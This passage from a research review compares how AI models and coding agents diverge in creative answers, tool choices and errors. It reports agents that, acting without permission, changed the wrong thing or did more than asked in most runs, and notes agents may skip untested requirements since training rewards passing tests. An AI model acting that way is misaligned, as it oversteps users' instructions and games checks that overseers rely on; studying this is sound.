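| Request | Within models | Between models | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.191 | 0.150 | 0.341 |
| Poet version | about 0.33 | about 0.11 | 0.443 |

On this estimate, the between-model share falls from 44% to about a quarter. A user who asks for startling imagery gets a less predictable metaphor, but their choice of model probably matters less to the result. In this case, the total variety of AI output rises while the divergence between models falls.

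It is unclear whether the rewordings produced more ideas or only more varied wording. In the two versions tested (the poet and the instruction to differ from other models), the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. But the share of responses it couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%, and the number of distinct ideas didn't rise by more than chance could explain. The experiment also didn't assess the quality of the new metaphors.

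Still, the rewordings show that a model can write a wider range of answers than it gives to a plain request. The operator can add a line about originality to the system instructions without the user doing anything, so part of the sameness that users see would come from the operator's choice to leave that line out.

### Comparing models with people

None of these results shows whether models are more alike than people are. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, but they suspected that AI had written most of the answers they received, so they didn't use them.

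Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, made that comparison with three standard creativity tests. In the Alternative Uses Test, people list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they start from a given word and write the next word that comes to mind, up to 20 times. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

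They gave the tests to 22 models and to 114 people recruited online, 12 of whom they later removed for answering suspiciously fast or failing attention checks, which left 102. For the main comparison, they kept one model from each of seven developers, so that closely related models wouldn't inflate the similarity. They then measured the cosine distance between the answers of each pair of models and each pair of people.

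| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the distances. By convention, 0.8 or more counts as large. The models' individual answers scored about as high for originality as people's did, slightly higher on two tests and slightly lower on Forward Flow. Each model's answer therefore looks reasonably original until someone compares it with other models' answers.

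Models might also look alike because they format their answers similarly. Wenger and Kenett tried three versions of the instructions for the Alternative Uses Test to bring the length of each use closer to people's, and the gap hardly changed. When they kept only one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 between models and 0.850 between people. That gap is about half the original, with an effect size of 1.1. So format, or something else about longer answers, may account for a good part of the gap on this test, but not all of it. The other two tests fix the form of the answer in advance, and the effects there were still large.

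Asking for creativity made different models' answers somewhat less alike. System instructions that demanded bold and original answers and promised the model $200 for the highest score raised the distance between models from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 between people. Even telling the models to be as bland as possible raised the distance between them to 0.492, perhaps because the instruction pushed them away from their usual answers in different directions.

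To check that their participants hadn't used AI, Wenger and Kenett compared them with people who took the same tests before language models were common. The earlier participants' answers varied more on the Alternative Uses Test and less on the other two, but the overall result was similar. This comparison is the best evidence in these studies that models are more alike than people, because the earlier participants almost certainly didn't use AI.

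The result rests on only 21 pairs, formed from seven models that date from 2024. The significance tests overstate the certainty because they treat the pairs as independent, even though each model appears in six of them. The tests given to people and models also reward people for drawing on their own knowledge and experience, which differ from person to person, while the models all received only the same few lines of text. A model that knew something about each user might give more varied answers.

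The published version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), also concludes that models' responses resemble each other far more than people's do.

### Whether models are becoming more alike

Newer models don't seem to give more varied responses to the same request than older ones do. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including several from 2026, and found an average within-model similarity of 0.805, which is in line with what Jiang and colleagues reported for older models.

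Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, examined whether different models were becoming more alike over time. They tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, on the Alternative Uses Test and on the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. They grouped the models into nine periods by release date and, within each period, compared only models from different providers. On the Alternative Uses Test, the average distance between models fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the 100 requests, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

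The direction of the trend didn't depend on which model represented each company. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with a random model from each company in each period, and the distance fell every time. But repeating the analysis this way doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of requests, and the Alternative Uses Test had only ten objects. Patel and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

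The study can't show whether the models' differences from each other are shrinking, because it collected only one response per model for each request. The average distance between two responses from different models has two parts:

1 − c = (1 − w) + (w − c)

The first part is how much a model varies from run to run, and the second is how much the models differ beyond that. If newer models only repeat themselves more, w rises, and c can rise with it while the difference between w and c stays the same. In the data from Schaeffer and colleagues, run-to-run variation made up more than half of the distance between responses from different models. A fall from 0.50 to 0.40 could therefore come entirely from models becoming more repetitive. Newer models may also write longer lists of uses, which would tend to make the lists more alike as a whole. Collecting several responses per model would settle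 whether repetition explains the fall, and comparing lists of the same length would help show whether length does.

### Why the same number supports opposite conclusions

If different models give nearly the same answers to a request, cross-model divergence is low and, by the proposed measure, the model decided little. But Jiang and colleagues worry that repeated exposure to such similar outputs will make human thought more uniform, and Wenger and Kenett worry that models will push users towards similar ideas whichever model they choose.

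Cross-model divergence measures how the outcome would change if a user switched to another model, whereas the studies examine how it would change if people worked without one.

On the Alternative Uses Test, the answers of two people working alone were 0.738 apart on average. If each had instead copied the answer of a different model, their answers would have been about 0.459 apart, or probably closer still if both had used the same model. The group would have lost much of its variety, and no individual could have avoided that by switching models, since another model would have offered much the same uses.

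Users usually change a model's answer by rejecting some suggestions, combining others with their own and writing parts themselves. Even so, in an experiment by Doshi and Hauser that Wenger and Kenett describe, writers who had help from ChatGPT produced stories that were more creative, but also more similar to each other, than those of people working alone. That experiment used a single model, and the comparison across models suggests that giving each writer a different one would have restored only part of the lost variety.

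The high similarity doesn't prove the worrying reading either. Wenger and Kenett measured how spread out the models' answers were and how spread out people's were, but not how far the models' average was from people's. The distances between models could be the same whether the models all give the answers that people give most often or cluster around answers that few people would give. Cross-model divergence omits the distance from the models' average to a human reference, and none of these studies estimates it. For metaphors about time, the models may well be near the human average, since the comparison with a river goes back at least to Heraclitus. Even then, they could make a culture more uniform, because everyone would get the typical answer.

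The disagreement matters most to anyone who tracks these numbers over time. Patel and colleagues warn that if models continue to converge, people may gradually lose agency in creative work they do with AI. Someone who measured AI's influence only by how much models differ could conclude from the same convergence that its influence was shrinking.

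## What coding agents choose when the request leaves it open

Coding agents' choices of tools are easier to compare than whole texts, and several studies have counted them.

### Twenty kinds of tool and no names

The caching rates in earlier sections come from Amplifying, a firm that studies which developer tools AI models pick. For its largest study, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) ran Claude Code on four small starter projects: a web application, a Python service, a browser-only application and a command-line tool. They wrote 100 prompts, with five wordings for each of 20 categories such as databases, payments and testing. No prompt named a tool. Typical ones were "add user authentication" and "i need a database, what should i use".

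For each project, Ong and Vikati gave every suitable prompt three times to each of three versions of Claude (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6). They restored the project's files after each prompt, so every run started without the changes made by earlier ones. This produced 2,430 responses. Claude Code read its own responses and identified one main tool in 2,073 of them.

According to Ong and Vikati, the three versions had the same top tool in 18 of 20 categories, but their breakdown by project shows less agreement. Not every category applies to every project, which leaves 54 combinations of category and project, and all three versions had the same top tool in 38 of them (70%). The count by category misses, for example, a disagreement in the web application, where Sonnet 4.5 usually picked Prisma as the library for accessing the database (79% of answers) and Opus 4.6 picked its rival Drizzle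 every time.

Using a model to extract the answers adds some error. When Ong and Vikati checked 50 extractions by hand, about 85% were right. The percentages also leave out the 357 responses with no identifiable tool. In 136 of those, Claude Code asked a clarifying question, which is also a way of handling an open choice.

Amplifying also has a commercial interest in the results. Its July 2026 follow-up, *What Fable Actually Chooses*, advertises private benchmarks to makers of developer tools, so the firm benefits if agents' choices look important and open to influence. It has published its data, so others can check the counts.

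### Claude Code against Codex

*What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compared Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.3. Ong gave both agents 60 prompts in 12 categories and ran each prompt three times on whichever of five projects it suited. People reviewed all 1,470 responses and, in 224 of them, changed the main tool that a program had recorded.

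The two agents had the same top pick in 7 of 12 categories. In six of those seven, the pick was custom code, meaning that the agent wrote the feature itself instead of using an existing product. Custom code can still differ between agents. When both built a system for controlling what different users may do, they chose the same four roles (owner, admin, member and viewer), but Codex added a working sign-in demo, while Claude Code left that part as a placeholder.

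Comparing only top picks also loses information. For feature flags, which are switches that turn a feature on for some users, both agents most often wrote custom code, so this counts as agreement. But Codex picked a product called Statsig in 27% of its answers, and Claude Code never did. Scheduled tasks count as a disagreement, although the agents picked Vercel Cron, one of the leading options, at nearly the same rate (20% and 23%).

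Claude Code and Codex differed most over what should run a project's JavaScript code. Claude Code picked Bun in 19 of 30 answers (63%), while Codex picked it in 4 of 30 (13%) and more often stayed with Node.js, the established choice. These counts exaggerate the difference in at least one case, where a reader labeled two quite similar answers as opposite choices. Asked whether there was "something faster than what we have", Codex said to keep Node.js but suggested Bun as one way to install packages faster. Claude Code recommended Bun but added that the web server itself would still run on Node.js.

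### How much of the caching choice depends on the version

Amplifying's July study repeated the original prompts on two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Claude Code wrote its own cache in 0% of caching answers with Sonnet 4.5, 27% with Opus 4.5, 33% with Opus 4.6, 46% with Opus 4.8 and 57% with Fable 5.

If custom code counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the average across the five versions, weighted equally, is 0.326, so the total variance is 0.326 × 0.674, or 0.220. The variance between the versions' rates is 0.037. Differences between versions explain about 17% of the total variance, or about 14% after the small-sample correction if each version gave roughly 26 answers. Measured with entropy instead, the divergence between versions is 0.163 bits out of a total of 0.911, or 18%.

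The other 83% of the variance mixes the effects of the project, the wording of the prompt and chance. For the first three versions, Ong and Vikati give enough detail to separate out the project. These are the shares of answers that picked Redis:

| Version | Web application | Python service |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 93% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11% | 46% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29% |

With the six cells weighted equally, the version explains about 24% of the variance in whether an answer picked Redis, the project explains 15%, and the interaction between them explains less than 1%. The remaining 61% comes from wording and chance. These figures are rough because each cell contains only 9 to 15 answers, but they show that the project matters a good deal even when both projects are nearly empty. Chance also matters, since three runs of the same version on the same caching prompt all picked the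 same tool in only 47% of cases, compared with 73% across all categories.

The result also depends on what counts as Redis. In the web application, Opus 4.6 picked Upstash, a company that runs Redis for its customers, in 23% of answers. Ong and Vikati counted Upstash as a separate tool. Counting it as Redis would raise the 0% in the table to 23% and make the versions look more alike.

The categories of custom code and Redis also overlap. Fable 5 wrote 16 caches and, in a note with each one, named Redis as a later replacement. In one answer for the Python service, it explained that a simple in-memory cache suits a single-process program and that Redis could replace it once there were several processes. Sonnet 4.5 asked for permission to add Redis from the start, with an in-memory cache as a fallback. In both designs, a growing service would end up on Redis.

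### Continuous integration

Continuous integration means building and testing code automatically whenever somebody changes it. No prompt named GitHub Actions, GitHub's own service for this, but coding agents chose it in 152 of 162 answers (94%) in the first study, and Fable 5 later chose it in all 55 of its answers.

The ten exceptions in the first study all used a Vercel service and came from the web application. The rates for GitHub Actions were about 92%, 95% and 94% for the three versions. Version explains about 0.2% of the variance, and the divergence between versions is about 0.001 bits. With this many answers, three identical versions would show about 0.009 bits by chance, so these results don't suggest that the versions differ.

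The request still left the choice open, since in the same answers Claude Code offered GitLab CI and CircleCI as second choices 14 times each and Jenkins 6 times. If these three, GitHub Actions and Vercel's service would all have met the request, its latitude was 2.3 bits. Switching between these versions would have changed almost nothing, even though the user hadn't made the choice.

The existing project may have determined part of the choice. In one published answer, Claude Code cites the project already being on GitHub as a reason. GitHub Actions is the obvious choice for someone who keeps their code there.

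### Academic studies of libraries and languages

Twist, Harman and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment with more repetition in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025). They sent short requests such as "Write the initial python code for a backend API web server" to eight models, 100 times each, without system instructions or a scaffold. The models came from six developers. Some are small, and all are old by now, with the newest from late 2024.

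For a database project, all eight models used the SQLAlchemy library in at least 99% of responses. They differed much more on two other projects. For a web server, six models used Flask, an older Python web framework, in at least 98% of responses, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it in only 39% and used the newer FastAPI slightly more often. For a neural network, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always used PyTorch, while most of the others preferred TensorFlow or Keras.

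Both these results and Amplifying's fit the same calculation:

| Choice | What was compared | Average rate | Share of variance between models or agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions for continuous integration | 3 versions of Claude | 94% | 0.2% |
| Custom code for caching | 5 versions of Claude | 33% | 17% |
| Bun to run JavaScript | Claude Code and Codex | 38% | 26% |
| SQLAlchemy for a database project | 8 models | over 99% | under 1% |
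| Flask for a web server | 8 models | 88% | 43% |
| PyTorch for a neural network | 8 models | 17% | 75% |

The last three rows aren't directly comparable with the first three. Twist and colleagues sent every model the same request, so the variance not explained by differences between models is due to chance alone. Amplifying's studies used several wordings and projects, which added other variance and made the models' share smaller.

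The figure for PyTorch depends heavily on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which always used the library, while the other seven models seldom or never did. Without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the models' share of the variance falls from 75% to 15%, so it would be misleading to say that models in general differ a lot on deep learning libraries.

Twist and colleagues found that models' library preferences were more alike on short programming tasks than on new projects. They ranked each model's libraries by how often it used them and compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On the short tasks, the median for pairs of models was 0.53, and every pair was significantly similar. On new projects, only 16% of the comparisons were significant. This is partly because many models used just one or two libraries per project, which leaves little to rank, but the models also seem to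 differ more on the decisions that shape a whole project.

### What models recommend and what they write

Results on programming languages suggest that asking a model which tool it would choose is a poor way to find its default. Twist and colleagues asked eight models for the initial code of a "low-latency trading platform", a system in which tiny delays cost money and for which Python is a poor fit. Six of the models wrote it in Python at least 96% of the time. When asked to rank languages for the same task, seven of the eight put C++ first, and none put Python above third. Across five such projects, the language a model used most matched its first recommendation in only 7 of 40 cases.

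One extra sentence in the prompt could change this. When GPT-4o-mini was told to list the best languages first and use the list to inform its choice, its use of C++ for the trading platform rose from 0% to 100%. A Qwen model's use rose from 0% to 96%. The added sentence named no language, so the user still hadn't chosen one. Models that reason before they write, as most leading ones now do, may follow their own recommendations more closely without being told to. But the result shows that a default can be almost perfectly consistent and still depend on wording that expresses no preference among the options.

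The model would have recommended C++ to a user who asked for advice, but written Python for one who asked for code. This makes it harder to judge whether the code departs from what users want. Someone estimating what informed users would choose might treat the model's own recommendation as weak evidence. On that evidence, the code departs from what those users would choose, even though nearly all the models wrote Python.

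### How much the project settles

Amplifying's projects were close to empty, but they still influenced the agent's choices. In Amplifying's results for Fable 5, the top pick changed with the project in 13 of 20 categories. For example, the model usually chose Vercel to deploy the web application and Docker to deploy the Python service. Some of these picks hardly count as choices. An agent adding an interface to a project already written with FastAPI will use FastAPI, as happened every time in the first study.

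Existing code in a project can determine more of an agent's choices, but experiments by Zhu and colleagues show that its effect depends on where the code is. When an agent added a function for handling tasks, it used the less common option in 96% of runs if three existing task files all used that option, but in only 4% if the three files were about projects, another part of the same program. Moving a single example from one task file to another could change the rate from 0% to 100%. Two researchers could therefore both report that a project "contained an example" and measure completely different defaults.

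Written instructions steer coding agents more reliably than code examples do. Zhu and colleagues gave agents existing code that all conflicted with a chosen option, then told them that the new option took priority. The agents produced working code with that option in 59 of 60 runs. They did so in 38 of 60 when the task included only a short code example of the option, and never did so without guidance. A sentence in an instruction file that an agent reads at the start can therefore leave the model almost no say in a choice, even if the user's request never mentions it.

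In everyday work, agents seem to make few large choices about tools. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that agents had proposed to existing software projects. The agents imported libraries in 29.5% of them but added a new outside library in only 1.3%. They also used a wider range of libraries than models had in studies without agents, presumably because different projects already contained different libraries. Amplifying's percentages therefore describe what happens when an agent has to choose, and give little indication of how often it has to. A few early choices can still determine much of how a project develops.

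### Training data, dates and brands

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both have a training cutoff (the date of the newest material in their training data) of January 2026, compared with August 2025 for the three older versions. Amplifying compared their most common picks on 248 prompts that both had answered. The picks matched 95% of the time on whether to write custom code or use an existing tool, and 80% of the time on the exact tool. Across all categories, the two models wrote custom code in about 21% of answers, compared with 11% to 14% for the older versions. Amplifying concludes that models of the same generation share a tendency to write custom code, but that their choice of specific tool is less consistent.

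The 95% agreement is well above the roughly 67% expected by chance from two models that each built custom code 21% of the time, regardless of the prompt. The explanation is less certain. Amplifying ran the older versions in February and the newer two in June, so the newer two probably also ran in a later release of Claude Code, with different system instructions. They also share a developer, which probably trained them in similar ways. Testing whether the cutoff explains the agreement would require running old and new models in the same release and comparing pairs that share a cutoff with pairs that don't.

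The 80% is harder to interpret because some of the disagreement between the two models is probably chance. In the February data, two runs of the same version on the same prompt picked the same tool about 81% of the time. Taking each model's most common pick removes some of this noise, but probably not all of it. In Amplifying's main example, a prompt asking which feature-flag service to use, Fable 5 picked PostHog in all nine runs and Opus 4.8 picked it in five. If both had the same preferences, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, and this is one of 248 prompts.

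Ong, in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, argues that training data is the most important cause of these preferences, and two observations fit this explanation. Publicly available versions of the instructions for Claude Code and Codex name no frameworks or databases, and Claude Code's instructions tell the model to imitate the existing code, which gives little guidance in an empty project. Newer models also tend to pick newer tools, such as Drizzle instead of Prisma.

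Ong's other evidence is weaker. Different wordings of a request led to the same top pick in about 76% of cases, which shows that wording often doesn't matter. Ong attributes this stability to the training data, but a scaffold that stayed the same across all the wordings would produce it too. So would later training that rewarded models for simple programs with few outside parts, which might also explain the rise in custom code.

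### Separating the model from its scaffold

Ong's comparison of Claude Code and Codex changed both the model and the scaffold, since the two products gave their models different instructions and possibly different tools. In the published examples, Codex usually supports its recommendations with links to vendors' documentation and prices, while Claude Code gives none. In one example, Codex also reports that it couldn't install packages because its environment blocked the network. A model might well choose differently if it could look up current prices or couldn't install anything. The 50-point difference over Bun therefore measures the effect of switching products, which is what a buyer needs to know, but doesn't isolate the effect of switching models.

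Running every model in every scaffold can separate the model's effect on behaviour from the scaffold's. A researcher runs models A and B in scaffold 1, then runs both again in scaffold 2. The difference between the models within one scaffold is due to the models, and the change in one model's behaviour between scaffolds is due to the scaffold. If the models differ more in one scaffold than in the other, model and scaffold interact.

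Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, made part of this comparison for the choice between acting and asking. They built 69 tasks from routine software operations, such as deleting an old code branch or rolling back a release. Each task had 32 versions of its instruction, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents could act without asking for permission.

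Unlike the choice of a cache, each of these tasks has one intended action, so an agent that deletes the wrong branch has made a mistake. When an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination of model and scaffold. But whether an agent asks first is also a default, and it determines whether the user or the agent supplies the missing detail.

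The table shows the share of runs in which each model asked a question. One column gives the results in OpenCode, an open scaffold that works with models from different companies, and the other gives the results in the scaffold made by the model's own developer.

| Model | In OpenCode | In its developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 44.5% (Claude Code) |
| Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 31.8% (Codex) |
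| DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | not tested |

Within OpenCode, where only the model differs, the highest and lowest rates of asking are 36.6 points apart. Moving Haiku to Claude Code changed its rate by 6.2 points, while moving Codex-5.1-mini to Codex changed its rate by 21.3. Ji and colleagues conclude that whether an agent asks depends mainly on the model but also on the scaffold. That seems a fair reading for Haiku and DeepSeek, but the scaffold tripled the rate for Codex-5.1-mini.

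Comparing finished products would have hidden much of the difference between the models. In their developers' scaffolds, Haiku and Codex-5.1-mini are 12.7 points apart, but in OpenCode they are 27.8 points apart:

44.5 − 31.8 = (38.3 − 10.5) + (44.5 − 38.3) − (31.8 − 10.5) = 27.8 + 6.2 − 21.3 = 12.7

Each developer's scaffold made its model ask more, but Codex had a much larger effect, which partly cancelled the difference between the models. The scaffolds could equally have widened that difference, so comparing two products can overestimate or underestimate how much the models contribute.

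Ji and colleagues tested five of the nine possible combinations of three models and three scaffolds. They didn't run Haiku in Codex or Codex-5.1-mini in Claude Code, so it isn't clear whether Codex would make any model ask more or only the model built for it. They suggest that Codex gives its model an explicit tool for asking the user, which OpenCode may not do. Adding or removing such a tool would be a simple way to test this, but they didn't try it.

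How often agents ask also depends on which part of the instruction is vague. The agents asked more often as the target became less certain. As the intended action became vaguer, the rate for Haiku in Claude Code rose from 30.2% to 63.1% at the third of four levels, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent an obvious question, such as which of three branches to delete, while a very vague purpose gives it nothing specific to ask. Testing only one kind of vagueness could therefore produce a quite wrong estimate of the models' tendency to ask. Raising the possible damage hardly changed how often the agents acted.

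### Company ownership and steering

OpenAI owns Statsig and Anthropic owns Bun. In Ong's comparison, each company's agent picked its own company's product much more often than the other agent did (27% against 0% for Statsig, and 63% against 13% for Bun). Ong says the data can't show that the companies trained or instructed their models to favour these products.

Large differences also appear where neither company owns the product. Codex picked Cloudflare Workers for running code close to users in 49% of answers, compared with 9% for Claude Code. For text messages, Claude Code picked Twilio in 59% of answers and Codex in 25%. If ordinary reasons can produce differences of 34 or 40 points, they could also explain the 27-point difference over Statsig. The 50-point difference over Bun is the largest in the study, but it isn't far enough above the others to be strong evidence of steering. Ong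 included the categories containing Statsig and Bun because of the acquisitions. If each difference had been equally likely to go either way, there would have been a one in four chance that both agents picked their own company's product more often than the other agent did.

Claude Code clearly had information about Statsig, since it mentioned the product in 28% of its answers about feature flags, but it never made Statsig the main pick. This could be because Anthropic trained its models to avoid a competitor's product, or because the model ranked PostHog and custom code higher. The public instructions that Ong examined make it less likely that the agent was explicitly told to recommend the company's own tool, but they can't rule out an effect of training.

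Models that finished training before the companies bought these products would provide better evidence. If an older Claude model already preferred Bun by a similar margin, the purchase can't have caused the preference. If the preference appeared only in later versions, and not in other companies' models from the same period, steering would become more plausible, though a change in training data could still explain it. Running both models in OpenCode would also show whether the preference comes from the model or from the product around it.

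## Defaults that all models share, and how to detect them

Three versions of Claude nearly always chose GitHub Actions, even though no prompt named it. Comparing the versions can't show whether this choice reflects what most developers want or a shared habit from training.

### Why models fill gaps in the same way

Models could share a default because developers train them on much of the same text, adjust them afterwards with similar methods, or train one model on text that another generated. They could also share it because they all correctly predict what most people want.

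Wrong answers to factual questions help separate that last explanation from the others. Two models that give the same right answer may both know it, but knowledge can't explain why two models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using multiple-choice results for 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 60% on Stanford's. Random guesses among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time, respectively.

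More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies. According to the study's regression for Stanford's leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimate rises to about 74%, while having the same developer adds only 2 points. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the same gain in accuracy adds about 5 points, a shared developer about 7 and a shared architecture about 8.

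Some of this agreement may be harmless. Kim and colleagues point out that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, though some are closer to being right and better models may choose them more often. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, because all the models that answered correctly would be counted as making the same error.

How widely models share an error also varies by question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most common wrong answer. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100% across the questions, so a researcher has to check each gap in a request separately.

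Shared errors can have large effects even when organisations use different models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, almost every applicant would have got at least one interview, but about 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates, but an applicant whom nearly all the models rank low gains little if one firm switches models.

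The most direct evidence on overlapping training data comes from small models. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, from image classifiers to simple text generators, and varied how many training examples each pair shared. Pairs with more overlap tended to have more similar internal representations, which are the lists of numbers a model computes from an input. Giving the two models more similar tasks had the same effect, and doing both had the strongest effect. Large models also share training data, since GPT, Llama and PaLM all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. But the experiment didn't measure choices, and two models with similar representations can still make different ones, such as which cache to use.

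After this first stage, developers usually train a model further on people's preferences between answers. Kim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Wu and others in which a model's code varied less than the code in its training data, and the code from models with preference training varied least. This is evidence about variation within one model, and two models that are each consistent could still differ from each other. Preference training would make them choose the same option if, for example, raters at both companies liked short programs, but there seems to be no direct test of this.

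Developers sometimes deliberately train one model to imitate another, a process called distillation, so the two should share many defaults. Models can also learn from another model's output by accident, when they train on web pages that contain AI-written text. Outsiders can't tell how much either process contributes to shared defaults, because developers rarely publish their training data. Kim and colleagues found one pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

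Correct inference is the hardest explanation to test because it requires a record of what people want. If correct inference were the main cause of agreement, better models should agree more. Kim and colleagues found that they do, but on wrong answers, which correct inference can't explain. Comparing models' answers with people's answers gives better evidence, and the study of legal judgments described below contains some close matches.

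### Why agreement isn't enough

Agreement between models is evidence that they have understood users only if it is more common when they have than when they haven't. Suppose a researcher thinks a default is equally likely to match what most users want or to be a mere habit. If models agree 95% of the time in both cases, seeing them agree leaves the two explanations equally likely. On factual questions, agreement is evidence that models are right, because two models that are both right must agree, while two that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time on Stanford's leaderboard. For details that a request leaves open, nobody has measured how often models agree when they have understood users or when they haven't.

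*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* showed that the same problem arises when one model writes the same program repeatedly. Adding more models doesn't solve it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

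*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses a majority of models to judge whether a coding task was clear. Its system, TestJack, checks whether solutions that passed a benchmark's tests really do what the task asked. It writes extra tests, keeps the ones that the benchmark's reference solution passes, and runs them on the models' solutions. When a solution fails a test for something that the task implied but never stated, either the model missed something it should have inferred or the task description was unclear.

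To decide whether an unstated requirement is ambiguous or something a reader could infer, Yao and colleagues count how many models skip it. A model skips it if most of its solutions that passed the official tests fail the new test. If at most half of the models skip the requirement, TestJack classifies it as inferable and marks the failing solutions as wrong. If more than half skip it, TestJack classifies it as ambiguous and attributes the failures to the description. By this rule, 34 of 128 tasks had at least one ambiguous requirement.

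One of these tasks involved a log window that scrolls down as new entries arrive. The description introduced a flag for whether the window is following the end of the log, but didn't define its value when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution sets the flag to false in that case. All 30 of the models' solutions set it to true for an empty window, because an empty window is already at its end. The divergence on this choice is zero, even though the reference solution shows that the other reading was possible.

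The majority rule treats the tested models as stand-ins for competent readers. That would be reasonable if models misread descriptions independently of one another. If most of them misread in the same way, the rule wrongly attributes their error to the description. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that agents may recognise a requirement but skip it, because training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for untested behaviour, and scaffolds often include instructions to make minimal changes.

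The result also depends on which models are in the pool. Three of the six models were versions of Claude Opus, two were versions of GPT and one was Gemini. When all six have passing solutions, a default shared by the three versions of Claude becomes the majority choice if only one other model shares it.

TestJack still has an advantage over counting agreement, because it checks every test against a reference solution from outside the pool. If most models skip a requirement that the reference solution meets, that requirement is a good place to look for a shared default. But a single reference solution can't show what most people would want.

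### Choosing a reference

Estimating how far the average model, m, is from what people want requires a reference distribution, Q. Candidates for Q differ in cost and in what they measure.

The most obvious reference is what people do with the same request. A researcher could give the caching request to 100 programmers and record where they keep the cached copies. This would show whether models choose differently from programmers, but each answer might take hours of skilled work. Programmers might also avoid Redis because it takes an hour to set up, but accept it from a tool that does the setup for them.

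Asking users comes closest to measuring departure. The researcher lets people send their own requests, then shows them the options and asks which one they wanted. Answering takes a few seconds, and the people answering are the ones the choice affects. However, many users won't have thought about the question, and some won't understand the options. After seeing the output, they may also approve of whatever they got. It is therefore better to ask after they send the request but before they see the result, and to accept "no preference" as an answer.

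Comparing a finished model with its base model, the version before preference training, shows what later training changed. If the developer has released the base model, running it takes only computing time. But a base model continues text instead of following requests, so the researcher has to present the request as the start of a document, and the choice of document can affect the result. Both models also learned from the same web pages, so a default that comes from those pages will appear in both and look neutral.

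Older or independently trained models are also cheap to run. Models trained before AI-written text became common online could help show whether a default spread from one model to others. But these older models make more mistakes and can't choose tools that didn't exist when they were trained. Models from different companies share errors, which suggests that having separate developers doesn't guarantee that models are independent.

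An even spread over the K feasible options is a baseline that requires no data collection. The average model's distance from this baseline is its lean, log₂ K − H(m), where H(m) is the entropy of the average model's distribution. A large lean shows that the pool has a strong default, but not whether anyone minds that default. The lean also depends on how the researcher divides the options.

For some questions, researchers can look for shared defaults by comparing models with existing human answers. Nguyen and Ahmad compared 12 models with survey data from 88 countries, using a map that positions populations by their answers to ten questions about values. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all fell in the half associated with self-expression rather than survival, a shared lean that is visible only in comparison with the countries. Changing only the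 tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries, so the shared direction is much better established than any model's exact position. The size of the lean also depends on which country's answers the researcher uses as Q.

Asking users before they see the output seems the best of these options for measuring departure. An even spread is a reasonable first check when there is no money for a survey.

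### Models and people on legal judgments

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked people and models the same vague questions. The law often requires people to behave "reasonably" without defining the word. The researchers asked for numbers in 25 such situations, including how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs. They recruited 500 people online and asked about half of them for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount. They asked 26 models from six companies only for the reasonable amount, 20 times each.

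The models' answers differed significantly from people's in overall distribution on 23 of the 25 questions and in spread on 20 of them. On 19 questions, one group tended to give higher numbers than the other. The tests somewhat overstate how certain these differences are, because they treat 20 answers from one model as independent, but many of the differences were large.

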